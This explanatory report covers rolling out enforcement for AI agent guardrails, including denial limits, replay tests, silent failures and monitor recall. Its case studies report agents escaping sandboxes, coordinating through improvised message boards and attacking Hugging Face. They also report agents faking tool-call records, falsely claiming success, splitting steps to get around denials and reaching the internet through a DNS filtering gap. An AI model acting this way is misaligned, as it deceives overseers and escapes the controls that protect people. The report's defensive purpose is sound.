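A limit on repeated denials stops an agent from retrying in a loop or searching for a way around the denial. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a limit in Claude Code. When the system denies an action, it gives the agent a reason and tells it to look for a safer approach. After 3 denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks a person. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex interrupts its current turn after 3 denials in a row or 10 within the last 50 reviews.

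False alarms do much less damage when the agent can continue after a denial. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions. If these errors are independent, a session with 200 harmless actions has a 55 percent chance of at least one false alarm, so more than half of such sessions would fail if every false alarm ended the session. When the agent can continue, a false alarm usually leads to one retry.

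But the errors are often correlated. If an agent's second and third attempts resemble the first, the same faulty rule may block all three, and the limit then ends a legitimate task. A team can check for this in the observe-mode log by counting conversations with several would-be blocks of the same kind.

### Replaying recorded actions

A team can learn some of this before it refuses any customer by recording the actions that agents propose and running them again under different policies. Zheng and colleagues did this in their study of checks on database changes. They saved 3,456 proposed actions from three models, then applied each check to the same actions in a real database while another program changed records between the agent's reading and its writing. Since the actions were identical, any difference in the results came from the checks.

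| Check before the write | Unsafe writes | Harmless writes blocked | Tasks safely completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3% | 0% | 56.2% |
| Block if anything in the system has changed | 0% | 39.2% | 34.1% |
| Block if this record has changed | 0% | 31.5% | 41.7% |
| Block if a fact the action depends on has changed | 0% | 0% | 73.3% |

All percentages are shares of the 3,456 actions. A task counts as completed if the record ends up correct, even if the other program made the change, so the completion rate can be higher with a check than without one. Zheng and colleagues chose the mix of harmless and harmful changes, so the table can be used to compare checks but not to predict any company's results.

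Replaying real proposals also exposed a fault that scripted tests had missed. One form of the check on changed records relied on the version number that the model wrote in its request. The scripted tests always supplied the correct number, and the check let through no unsafe writes. With the models' own requests, it let through 4.9 percent, because the models sometimes wrote a wrong number that happened to match the changed record.

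Before trusting a replay, a team should confirm that it produces the same decisions as the live system. Sankar and colleagues replayed the records of their guarded runs and reproduced all 7,720 decisions. If a replay's decisions differ from those in the live log, the log probably lacks something the policy used, such as the account's state at the time.

A replay of saved actions stops at the denial, so it can't show what the model would do next. To find out, Zheng and colleagues gave four models different notices after 1,839 blocks, all in cases where repeating the blocked action would have been unsafe.

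| What the notice told the model | Share of blocks after which the model tried again |
|---|---|
| The record has changed, with a copy that may be out of date | 48.2% |
| The record has changed, with its current contents | 26.6% |
| A required condition has failed, with the current contents | 5.2% |
| Which condition has failed, and the value found | 1.6% |

The wording of a denial therefore matters a great deal, but observe mode never tests it because the agent receives no denial. Most of the improvement came from showing the current record and saying that a condition had failed. Naming the condition added another 3.6 points, less than the 5 points set in advance as the smallest difference worth acting on. The models were small and open, and one of them, Llama-3.2-3B, tried again after 96.5 percent of the least informative notices. Larger models may behave better. The experiment also does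 not show whether a clear notice helps an agent continue when continuing would be right.

OpenAI used a fuller kind of replay before restoring access to its long-running model. It rebuilt a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and had the model work through them again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity, though its post gives no numbers. The post also notes that the model may not repeat the same action, because its behaviour is partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. One clean replay of a past case is therefore weak evidence, and a team should run each case several times.

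The shop can do the same on a small scale. It rebuilds some conversations that led to would-be blocks, connects the agent to a test payment account, and enforces the limit. If the agent splits the $620 refund into two payments, the shop needs a second rule on the total refunded per item before it promotes the first. The shop can also test the wording of the denial message. "Refunds above this amount need staff approval, so pass the request to staff" gives the agent something useful to do. Denial messages for fraud rules are better without the exact threshold, because an agent under an attacker's influence could use it to choose an amount that passes.

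### A small share of traffic and a way back

Enforcing a policy on only a few customers at first limits the damage if the forecast was wrong. The team should select customers rather than individual calls, and keep each customer in the same group throughout the trial. If the gateway enforced the policy on a random 5 percent of calls, an agent that retried after a denial would succeed 95 percent of the time, and the team would miss the effects it ran the trial to find.

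A policy in AgentCore can name the gateway it applies to, so the shop could send some customers through a second gateway and keep two copies of the limit. One copy would be enforced on the second gateway, while the other would only be observed on the main gateway.

The right share of customers to start with depends on how many denials the team expects. The shop's repaired policy would flag about 26 refunds in six weeks, 21 improper and 5 harmless. Enforcing it for one customer in ten would produce two or three denials in that time, too few to learn from, so the shop might start with half its customers. A large retailer can learn enough from 5 percent of its customers in a week.

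Operators should also test returning a policy to observe mode. On a test gateway, the operator switches the policy to enforcing and confirms that a $620 refund fails, then switches it back to observe mode and confirms that the same refund succeeds. AWS can take a few seconds to apply each change, so the operator should wait briefly before each test. The operator should practise with the setting for the individual policy rather than the one for the whole engine.

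The team should write down in advance what triggers a return to observe mode and who may order it at night. For the shop, one trigger could be 3 denials of manager-approved refunds in a day, since the exemption should have let them all through.

After the policy is switched back to observing, staff still have to find the customers it wrongly refused and pay them. In conversations still in progress, the denial remains in the text the agent is working from, so the agent may keep telling the customer that the refund is impossible. It is safer to restart those conversations or hand them to staff.

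### The first enforced days

As after any change of mode, an operator first sends a request the policy should deny, here a $620 refund on a dummy order, then checks the payment account to confirm that no money has moved. A status page that lists the policy as active is not enough, since Wu's report also showed enforcement as working when it wasn't. A second test confirms that a $480 refund still goes through. Both tests are worth repeating after each change to the agent, the gateway or the policy, and on every route the agent can take to the payment program.

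Next, the team should separate denials from technical failures. Of the 1,702 calls that Sankar and colleagues' guard stopped, 72 failed because of faults in the software connecting the guard to the test environment. Counting them as denials would make the policy look stricter than it is. OpenAI reports timeouts separately from denials in Codex and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove that an action is unsafe.

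Appeals show which denials people think are wrong. Codex lets a user open a list of recently denied actions and approve one for a single retry. In the shop, a customer could ask for a person to review a refusal. The team should track the number of appeals and the share that staff uphold. Many customers will not bother to appeal, so someone should also read a sample of denials that nobody appealed.

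The number of denials alone is a poor measure of how well enforcement is working. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that roughly 10 percent of sessions at one customer's company since mid-May 2026 included a denial. It takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but a classifier whose denials were mostly wrong could produce the same figure.

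A better measure is how many tasks people abandon. A denial can be correct under the policy and still leave the customer without what they asked for. In another case from *NOMOS*, a customer confirmed a flight booking, which failed because of a data-format error. The agent retried without asking, and the policy blocked the retry because it required a new confirmation. The agent could have asked for one, but it transferred the customer to a person instead.

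Some tasks fail even when nothing is denied, so the team needs a comparison. A staged rollout provides one because the policy keeps logging would-be blocks for customers who are still under observation. Suppose the retailer enforces a policy for 5 percent of its customers, and the policy flags 500 of 100,000 interactions a day.

| Flagged interactions in one week | Number | Ended without a result |
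|---|---|---|
| Customers under enforcement | 175 | 53 (30%) |
| Customers under observation | 3,325 | 266 (8%) |

Enforcement raised the share of abandoned tasks by about 22 percentage points (95 percent interval roughly 15 to 29). Staff have to read the 53 cases to learn how many of those customers wanted something legitimate.

The team should also watch for people getting around the policy. Trębacz and colleagues found that users tired of approval requests switched to an unrestricted mode or wrote exemptions that were far too broad. A sizable minority of users at OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python". In the shop, staff annoyed by refused refunds might start paying them through the older interface that bypasses the gateway. Denials would then fall, and the policy would appear to be working.

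## Why serious problems stay out of the log

A serious problem can be missing from the log because the activity bypasses the gateway, as with refunds paid through the older interface. It can also be missing because the rules don't yet cover it, each step is harmless on its own, it is too rare or seasonal to occur during the observation window, the check is broken, or an error appears as convincing text.

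The earlier study of Wu's agent system, a personal assistant with about 40 scheduled jobs, covered eight weeks in 2026. It recorded 22 incidents in which no error signal reached a person in a usable form, and the failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system's 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks kept passing during most of these incidents. A person found 70 percent of them by reading the output and noticing, for example, that the previous day's analysis had never arrived.

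That share comes from one system with an unusually attentive operator, so it may be lower elsewhere. Tests found almost none of the incidents, partly because a fault that a test catches never becomes a silent incident. The study also leaves out any failure that nobody had noticed by its end, so some failures may have stayed silent for longer than 60 days. The operator and an AI collaborator classified the incidents without an independent check.

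### Activity that bypasses the check

A gateway can't evaluate a call it never receives. Suppose an employee writes a short script on her laptop that reads complaints with a language model and pays refunds using a password borrowed from a colleague. If the script's calls bypass the gateway, they don't appear in its log. The script has no installer, so it isn't on the list of installed software either.

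*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a vendor's survey of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which about half the developers had at least one MCP server installed, some of them outside the central inventory. The paper's own detector looks for unapproved agents on Windows computers by combining several clues, including which online service a program contacts. On a test bench of 12 artificial agents, it found every agent in most of five repetitions. But any one scan had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an agent that ran intermittently, and the detector missed very short-lived agents altogether.

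The detector scans once an hour. An intermittent agent would have about a 4 percent chance of escaping eight scans if they were independent, but they may not be. For example, a script that runs for one minute at half past every hour could escape every scan that starts on the hour.

In the shop, a refund that bypassed the gateway would appear on the payment company's statement but have no matching call in the gateway's log. The team can test the routes it knows about by sending a dummy refund through each and looking for it in the log. To find the others, it can change the payment program's password, give the new one only to the gateway, and see who reports a failure.

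### Problems that the rules do not describe

People usually write a rule after something has gone wrong. The earlier study of Wu's system examined whether existing checks could have caught 15 incidents. They would not have fully prevented any of them, and would have given a partial warning for two. Twelve of the 15 had causes in areas that no check had ever covered. The checks added afterwards would block 13 of the incidents from happening again.

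The shop's policies cover refunds because it has lost money on them. If an attacker persuades the agent to issue $900 in store credit instead, the log records an allowed call to a permitted tool and no would-be block. The shop will probably first notice the problem in its accounts or through a complaint.

The team can test for this by asking someone who has not read the rules to invent unsafe cases, then counting how many the policy flags. In such a test, Wu's observer missed all four new kinds of fabrication.

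Scanners from outside suppliers need the same test. *After the Party* (2026) studied a public registry of skills, which are add-ons for the open-source agent software OpenClaw. The scanners' recall against a reference standard ranged from about 22 to 61 percent, and even a majority vote among them could not replace the standard. These figures count misses of all kinds, so a clean scan is weak evidence that a skill is free of even familiar dangers.

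### Harmless steps with an unsafe result

*Securing Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that allocates capacity on a 5G network and gradually gives less priority to the part reserved for public safety. Each change passes its local check, but together they make the network miss its required recovery time. In another example, a hospital agent moves several patient discharges earlier. Each change is justified on its own, but together they violate the care pathway's overall requirement for observation.

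This can happen without an attacker. The agent in Wu's system once wrote "task complete" in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The surrounding software treated any text in that file as an instruction to reply with a fixed acknowledgement when nothing needed attention. The gateway removed these acknowledgements from outgoing messages. Every component worked as designed, but the user received no replies for 13 hours.

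Giving a check more context helps only partly. The guard in *StepGuard* (2026) reads the context as well as the proposed action, but 47 of the cases it missed (17.5 percent) still involved risks that developed over several steps. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) judges the complete run before the agent's final reply is sent. That can reveal a dangerous combination of actions, but by then any payment the agent made during the run has already gone through. *PASTABench* (2026) therefore proposes a monitor that keeps the history and decides at each step whether to intervene.

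A monitor that follows one agent can miss a problem that two agents create together. Suppose the shop's sales agent gives a customer 20 percent back as a late discount, and the service agent then refunds the full original price. Both agents have followed their own rules, and the error appears only in the total the shop has paid back on that order. The team can run the same sequence on a dummy order and check whether anything reports that the customer received more than she paid.

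### Events too rare or seasonal for the window

Suppose a serious fault occurs in one out of 100,000 refund calls. In a six-week window with 13,800 calls, the shop has an 87 percent chance of never seeing it. Over a year of about 120,000 calls, the fault has a 70 percent chance of occurring at least once. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that people use language models so much that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent after release.

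*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a method for estimating some of these risks before the event occurs. The method estimates how likely each test query is to produce an unwanted output, then extrapolates how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of queries grows. It does not account for changes in the queries themselves.

A forecast based on October's refunds may fail in January, when people return gifts without receipts. Some events may not occur until someone causes them. For example, a backdoor in a poisoned model stays inactive until someone enters its trigger phrase.

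The log does not show which events are missing from it, so the team has to look at the calendar and list those that fell outside the monitoring period. The list might include the January sale, a supplier's bankruptcy and a product recall. For the sale, the team can run last January's requests through the policy in a test environment. For events with no past records, someone has to write the requests.

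### A check that has stopped working

A broken check can leave the same log as a working check with nothing to report. The 67 empty checks in Wu's system, for example, stored their code under a field name the program didn't read, so the program ran empty text, met no error and recorded a pass. This went on for months, until the operators introduced a violation on purpose and a new check failed to catch it.

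In the same system, a summary counted only checks that returned "fail". A check that crashed returned "error", so the summary left it out and reported that all the rules held.

Denied access can also be mistaken for a normal result. Backups to an external drive failed for 60 days because the operating system denied the backup job access to the drive. It also denied the diagnostic tools access, so they returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal. The operators later made the tools report denied access separately from an empty result. AgentCore's count of incomplete evaluations serves a similar purpose.

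Wu's observer had ten silent failures of its own, and its ordinary operation exposed none of them. In one, it looked for the job list in the wrong places and spent five days scanning three disabled jobs, while each daily run reported success.

A serious problem sometimes shows up as a number that stops varying. If a policy has raised two or three false alarms a week and then raises none for a month, the team should find out why before assuming the policy has improved. They can test it directly by sending it something it ought to flag.

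### Errors that become plausible text

When ordinary software fails, it often produces an error message or nothing at all. A language model can turn the same failure into a readable answer. The fabricated "platform crisis" in Wu's system began with one malformed character:

1. The character, in text collected from the web, cut short a request to a language model, and the server returned an error.
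2. A logging function wrote the error message to the channel that the program used for results.
3. The program saved the error messages as findings from the user's notes.
4. A second model call, which was supposed to find themes in these findings, wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, and the system sent it to the user.

The most important repair was to send diagnostic messages to a separate channel.

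Agents also claim to have done things they have not. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* compared agents' claims with the final state of the database in 9,876 simulated customer-service runs. In the retail tasks, agents falsely claimed success in nearly half of the failed runs, or about one in ten of all retail runs. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, they did so in only 3 percent of failed runs. The paper does not attribute the difference to the checking, because it had only one such group of tasks, with 15 false successes.

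When an agent reports a tool result without running any tool, a gateway may have nothing to log. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, found that agents did this in 0 to 42.5 percent of runs, depending on the model. This was largely due to the software around the agents. If a model wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same output, the software accepted the answer and ended the run before the tool could start. The rates therefore apply to that setup. One model called tools in 61 percent of runs there and in 93.5 percent through its built-in function-calling interface.

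If this happened in the shop, a customer would read that her $480 was on its way even though the agent had never requested the payment. The sign of the problem would be customers asking where their money is.

A second language model is a poor test for such errors. In the study of false success, no AI judge had an AUROC above 0.65, even with the full task specification, because the judges treated confident closing language as evidence of completion. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* reports that none of 30 model-written explanations of power-grid data flagged an injected false reading. The researchers tried only one size of false reading and did not compare the models with a simple detector, so a conventional alarm might have missed it too. A better test is to compare the agent's claims with a record that the agent did not write.

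### Planted events and liveness signals

Four methods can show whether a quiet log deserves trust, and a team needs more than one of them.

| Condition | Planted test events | Liveness signals | Independent record | Human reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity bypasses the check | On known routes only | No | Yes, if the other route leaves a record | Rarely |
| The problem is new | Only if someone thinks of it | No | If it causes a mismatch | Often, if the output looks wrong |
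| Only the sequence is unsafe | If someone plants the whole sequence | No | Through totals | If the reader sees the whole run |
| The event is rare or seasonal | Test the response but not the frequency | No | Only after it happens | Only after it happens, and by luck |
| The check has stopped working | Yes | Partly | If the record shows events it should have flagged | Slowly |
| An error becomes plausible text | If someone plants the error | No | Yes, for claims the record can contradict | Often, with the record at hand |

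A planted test event is a fake unsafe event that the team sends through the live system. The shop could send a $620 refund on a dummy order once a day, at a random time, and check that the log records a would-be block. A broken check would then go unnoticed for about a day instead of months. In observe mode the refund goes through, so the money should go to an account the shop owns.

The policy has to treat the dummy order like any other order. If the policy exempts test accounts, an event planted on one of them doesn't show how the policy handles real customers. Whoever plants the events should keep a list of them so that reviewers can exclude them from the error rates. A model may also respond differently to planted events than it would in ordinary use if it infers that someone is testing or watching it.

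Someone should follow the planted event all the way to the report that staff read. Wu found that if the observer failed to write its daily report, the program around it would still have recorded the day as "ok". A test that stopped at the policy's decision would have missed this fault.

A liveness signal is a regular message confirming that a check is running. It should include counts, such as "331 calls received, 331 evaluated, newest at 17:58". A bare "ok" is much less useful, because the 67 empty checks ran on schedule and could have sent it every day. The shop also needs planted events, because the counts would not show whether the rules inside the check are correct.

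The program that receives the signals should raise an alarm when they stop, and it should run on a different machine. Wu's observer and the watchdog that monitored it ran on the same computer, so both stopped whenever the computer went to sleep.

### Comparing the log with an independent record

The payment company's statement is a good independent record for the shop because it doesn't depend on the gateway. Staff can match each refund across three sources every week.

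| Agent's message to the customer | Gateway log | Payment statement | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises a refund | No call | No payment | The agent invented the refund |
| None | No call | Payment | Someone used another route |
| Promises a refund | Allowed call | No payment | The payment program failed |
| Promises one refund | One allowed call | Two payments | The payment program paid twice |

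The choice of record can greatly change the result. Gurram scored the same 306 runs of Gemini-2.0-Flash, an older Google model, in two ways. In a simple text comparison with a description of the task, 63.4 percent of the answers were rated correct, but only 5.6 percent were rated correct in a check of the tool calls, their arguments and the values they returned.

A record is less useful if the agent, or an attacker who controls the agent, can edit it. Wang and colleagues found few reports of tamper-evident records, which reveal later changes, among the systems they surveyed. The shop can avoid much of this problem by downloading the statement directly from the payment company with an account that the agent can't use.

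A refund can be improper even when the records match. If a hidden instruction in an email leads the agent to pay $480, the message, the log and the statement will all agree. Some outputs, such as bad advice about assembling a bunk bed, have no record to compare them with, so somebody has to read them.

### Reading the output as a user

After the early incidents, the operator of Wu's system began spending 30 minutes a week reading its output as a user, with no coding allowed. They looked at how many alerts were needless, how late messages arrived, how much information they contained and how good the answers were. Over the next two months, these sessions found more silent failures than the automated checks did.

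Gurram's results are less encouraging about human readers. Three people labelled 100 agent runs as correct or incorrect and agreed unanimously on 91. On 18 runs, their majority verdict differed from that of an automated check based on tool records. Gurram compared these 18 runs with the correct tool results, which supported the automated check in 16 cases and the people in none. The other two were unclear. In 8 of the 18, the agent had called no tool but had described a plausible result.

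The difference probably arose because Gurram's labellers saw only a description of each task, whereas the operator of Wu's system knew what it should have produced and could notice that something was missing. A reader in the shop should therefore see the order and the payment record alongside the conversation.

The reader should choose conversations at random, including those with no alerts. If she reads 30 conversations a week, she has a 96 percent chance each week of seeing at least one example of a fault that affects one conversation in ten, but only a 3 percent chance if the fault affects one in a thousand.

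## When warnings are logged and nobody acts

A person who finds a real problem in the log still has to get someone to act on it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model hub. OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of trouble in late May, more than six weeks earlier.

During the breach, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. Each agent ran in a sandbox meant to isolate it from the internet and from other agents. The agents could install software packages from an internal store called Artifactory, and they found each other and reached the internet through it.

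### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In August 2026 OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, which gives this sequence. The breach began on 11 July.

| Date in 2026 | What people or tools noticed | Response | Distance from the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes none | 46 days before |
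| 27 June | A security tool detects a port sweep, a systematic search for open network connections | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop | 14 days before |
| 5 July | After Artifactory crashes, responders find that someone has taken control of it | OpenAI takes it offline, rebuilds it and resumes testing on 7 July | 6 days before |
| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual activity on accounts linked to Artifactory | OpenAI stops the test and connects it to the breach the next day | 8 days after |

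The response on 27 June is the hardest to understand. Responders traced the port sweep to ExploitGym and learned that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to get into other parts of the network, yet OpenAI let the test continue and gives no reason for doing so. Exchanging messages with other agents was not part of the task, although a port sweep may have seemed normal in a test where agents are supposed to hack something.

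The crash a week later came from the same activity but got a much stronger response. OpenAI removed the shared password the agents had used, blocked the vulnerable functions and reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker. Responders had found the message board on 27 June, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about it or understand why it mattered. OpenAI had repaired the software without dealing with the agents' behaviour. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July and had a new message board later that day.

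OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It does not say how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless, so it is hard to judge how much the June alert should have stood out at the time.

An independent account confirms part of the sequence. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on six days they spent at OpenAI for METR, which evaluates AI models. They also date the takeover of Artifactory to 26 June, the crash to 4 July and the restart to 7 July. The only agent's record they saw from before the rebuild shows that agent discovering a message board. After the restart, about 1,200 agents used the main board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

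Their investigation did not cover the events of May, the safeguards, or OpenAI's response, and they had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out. OpenAI is therefore the only source for what staff knew and decided.

### Safeguards that were off during the test

OpenAI ran ExploitGym without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests in its products, because the classifiers would have hidden what the models could do. The agents also lacked the products' standing instructions and auto-review, the separate agent that checks Codex's riskier actions. According to the article *OpenAI* on Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, the company has acknowledged that its monitors for misaligned behaviour were also inactive in these tests.

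Measuring a model's full ability is a good reason to turn off blocking, but not monitoring. OpenAI could have run its checks in observe mode without affecting the scores. The hacking classifiers would not have helped much, since they would have flagged nearly every agent for doing its assigned task. Auto-review looks more useful, since it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested in preliminary experiments after the breach.

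OpenAI also claims that the monitoring it had deployed by August, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. In October the company added that in a simulation of the incident, the upgraded system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. Both claims are OpenAI's own reconstructions, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation.

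The independent account offers some support for the claim. Wijk and colleagues quote agents reasoning openly about cheating and the message board, so a monitor that read their reasoning would have had plenty to detect. But OpenAI built the current system after studying this incident, so its success on the replay is weak evidence that it would catch something new. The same was true of Wu's observer.

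The two accounts also seem to disagree about whether a monitor could have trusted the records. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those they examined, in which an agent faked the record of a tool call. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read. The fakes the investigators found were small tests, but a monitor that relied on those transcripts could have missed a larger deception.

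Even if the claim is right, an alert a day before the breach would have come much later than the one staff received on 27 June. It would have prevented the breach only if somebody had then stopped the test.

### What OpenAI's monitoring of coding agents had shown

By then, OpenAI already had a large programme to monitor the agents its employees use to write software. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes the programme as it stood in March. A model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end, including the conversation, the agent's reasoning and its tool calls. It assigned suspicious sessions a category and a severity, and people investigated them.

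The monitoring system raised roughly 1,000 moderate alerts across tens of millions of sessions over five months. No real session triggered the highest alert level. Less than 0.1 percent of traffic was outside the system, mostly in unusual or local set-ups.

The workload was manageable, at about seven moderate alerts a day, and the monitor found real problems. In one session, an agent that had been denied access tried to get around the restriction by disguising suspicious content and splitting it into small steps. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them, which made such incidents rarer but did not eliminate them.

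The absence of top-level alerts is much weaker evidence of how often serious problems occurred, because the monitor's recall is unknown. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not confidently measure how many cases the monitor missed in real traffic. It reported that the monitor had flagged every incident that employees reported separately, along with others they had not noticed. Recall could still be very low if employees and the monitor detect the same obvious problems.

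Suppose there were 2,000 real incidents, 200 obvious and 1,800 subtle. Employees report 50 of the obvious ones. The monitor catches all 200 obvious incidents and a tenth of the subtle ones, 380 in total. It has flagged everything employees reported and found 330 more incidents, yet its recall is only 19 percent.

Even a coverage gap of "less than 0.1 percent" could include many sessions, since 0.1 percent of 20 million is 20,000, or 20 times the number of moderate alerts. More importantly, the figure describes only OpenAI's coding agents. It would badly understate the gap for the whole company because, according to OpenAI's later report, monitoring had historically concentrated on coding and less on research work such as ExploitGym.

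Extending the March system to ExploitGym might not have been enough either, because that system reviewed sessions only after they ended, and many of the ExploitGym agents ran for several days. In the breach, agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to controlling parts of several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. A review half an hour after such a session ended could therefore easily have come too late.

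### How observe mode becomes permanent

A policy can stay in observe mode for years without anyone choosing to leave it there. The log grows, but there is no particular day when someone has to decide whether to start enforcing the policy. The setting normally stays in place until someone changes it, and if the person who was reading the log moves to another job, the policy keeps recording what it would have blocked, but nobody reads the log.

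Network security had this problem long before AI agents. TaoSecurity's account of disappointed customers who used detect-only mode suggests that some never moved on to blocking, though it gives no count.

The incentives favour delaying enforcement. If the furniture shop's manager enforces the refund limit and it blocks honest customers, they complain the same day and everyone knows it was her decision. If she leaves it in observe mode, the improper refunds are spread over months and may never be traced to her. She can also find a defensible reason for each delay, such as the January sale, a new model or a false alarm that needs another look.

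Good testing practice can delay enforcement, because each rewrite of the agent's instructions calls for a new observation window. If the window lasts six weeks and the team rewrites the instructions every month, the policy will never finish its trial. The team then has to freeze the instructions for six weeks, find enough traffic for a shorter window, or accept some uncertainty and enforce the policy for a small group of customers.

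Too many alerts can also stop a team from reaching a decision. The retailer's policy raises about 3,800 alerts a day, nearly all of them false. If staff read 500 a day in order of arrival, after 30 days they will have reached only the alerts from the fourth day. Any real problem they find by then is almost four weeks old, which makes it harder to investigate and nearly impossible to stop. Because staff read alerts every day, the log still appears to be monitored.

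Wider monitoring coverage usually makes the backlog of alerts longer unless someone also removes the useless ones. After its security incidents, METR (2026) reported increasing its monitoring coverage while working to eliminate "noise" alerts.

### Remedies and their costs

Four remedies address different parts of the problem, and the June alert is a useful test of each.

| Remedy | Likely effect on 27 June | Main cost |
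|---|---|---|
| A named owner who may stop the activity | One person has to make the decision and tell leaders about the message board | Staff on call at all hours |
| A response deadline | The test pauses unless staff can show quickly that the alarm is false | Interruptions from false alarms |
| An automatic pause if nobody answers | None, because staff did answer | Interruptions while people are asleep, and another system that can fail |
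| An expiry date for observe mode | Probably none, because it works over weeks | Decisions on incomplete evidence |

OpenAI's plan after the breach includes specifying which teams must join the response to such an incident and who may pause the activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. The need to clarify these powers suggests they were unclear in June, when on-call staff "advised" on whether to stop the test. The owner of the shop's refund limit needs the authority to switch it to enforcing without calling a meeting.

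Keeping someone responsible for warnings at all hours is expensive. A week has 168 hours, so filling one role around the clock takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for holidays and illness. A small shop can't afford that for refunds. It can make one person responsible during the day and have the gateway hold large flagged refunds overnight.

### A deadline that makes pausing the default

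Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the deadlines OpenAI announced in August. The monitoring system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the training run or test.

The important change is what happens when staff are unsure. In June the test continued because nobody decided that it had to stop, but under the new rule a test continues only if somebody can show that the alarm is false. OpenAI's technical report words this a little less firmly, saying that the teams "are expected to" pause.

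Whether pausing after an alarm is worthwhile depends on what share of alarms are real. Suppose a pause takes one day, and a serious incident leads to a two-week halt like the one OpenAI announced in August. If pausing prevents the incident, it saves the company time on average when more than 1 in 14 alarms is real. Counting the harm to Hugging Face as well would justify pausing even if a smaller share were real.

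The same rule would be impractical for the retailer's 3,800 daily alerts, of which about 1 in 420 is real. OpenAI pages staff around the clock only for the most severe alerts, such as an agent crossing a critical security boundary. A team therefore has to decide in advance which alerts are that severe. If it includes too many, people will learn to declare alerts false just before the half hour is up.

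### When the automatic pause failed

A deadline also needs a fallback in case nobody responds. OpenAI's August report describes work on software that would end tests if staff don't answer a page. About four weeks later, an incident during training showed how much can go wrong between an alert and a stop.

On 20 September an OpenAI research model contacted an outside chatbot through a gap it found in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into network addresses. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) gives the same times.

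Detection had improved a great deal since July, when agents reached the internet 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the test. The comparison is rough because the incidents were very different in scale. The September response was excellent in its time to acknowledgement, which was 18 minutes, but stopping the model took nearly three hours and missed the one-hour limit that the two deadlines imply.

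Teams should measure the time from the event to the stop and make sure that an acknowledgement doesn't cancel the automatic pause. Pressing "acknowledge" on a phone at night shows only that the message arrived. The timer should keep running until a person records a decision to continue or stop.

OpenAI paused training its most capable models after the September incident. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

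The company has since built a central stop switch called Control Room, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, a Russian-language news report. Before a model produces any output, the software that runs it checks with Control Room that the model's task still has permission. Once a person or a monitor orders a stop, the model stops within 35 seconds. The stop can be delayed because the software stores permissions briefly to avoid constant checks.

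If Control Room breaks down, it blocks all requests to the models it covers until it recovers. This prevents the kind of failure that occurred in September, but a fault in one service can now halt a large part of the company's research. Similarly, a shop's gateway could refuse every refund whenever it can't reach the policy engine. That may be reasonable for refunds above $1,000 but excessive for a $20 refund.

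A fast switch also saves time only after staff decide to use it. On 27 June the staff decided to let the test continue, so it would have continued with Control Room too.

Anyone who can trigger the alert can also trigger the automatic pause, and could use it to cause damage. A competitor who sends the shop's agent a few suspicious requests at 3 a.m. could stop its refunds until morning. The shop can limit this by pausing only the type of action that caused the alert, or only the customer account involved. It should also test the pause by sending a severe test alert at night, leaving it unanswered, and checking that payments stop.

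### Whether the newer monitoring works

OpenAI described its monitoring more fully in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026. The monitoring now covers every reinforcement learning run (training that rewards successful behaviour) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. This closes the gap that left ExploitGym unmonitored, at least for those models.

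The system also checks for missed cases. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that fast classifiers first screen the models' internal activity, with thresholds low enough to accept some false alarms. A random 5 percent of the activity they don't flag goes on to a second check, in which another model reads the agent's recent work. OpenAI can use this sample to estimate what the classifiers miss, but the estimate will leave out problems that the second check also misses.

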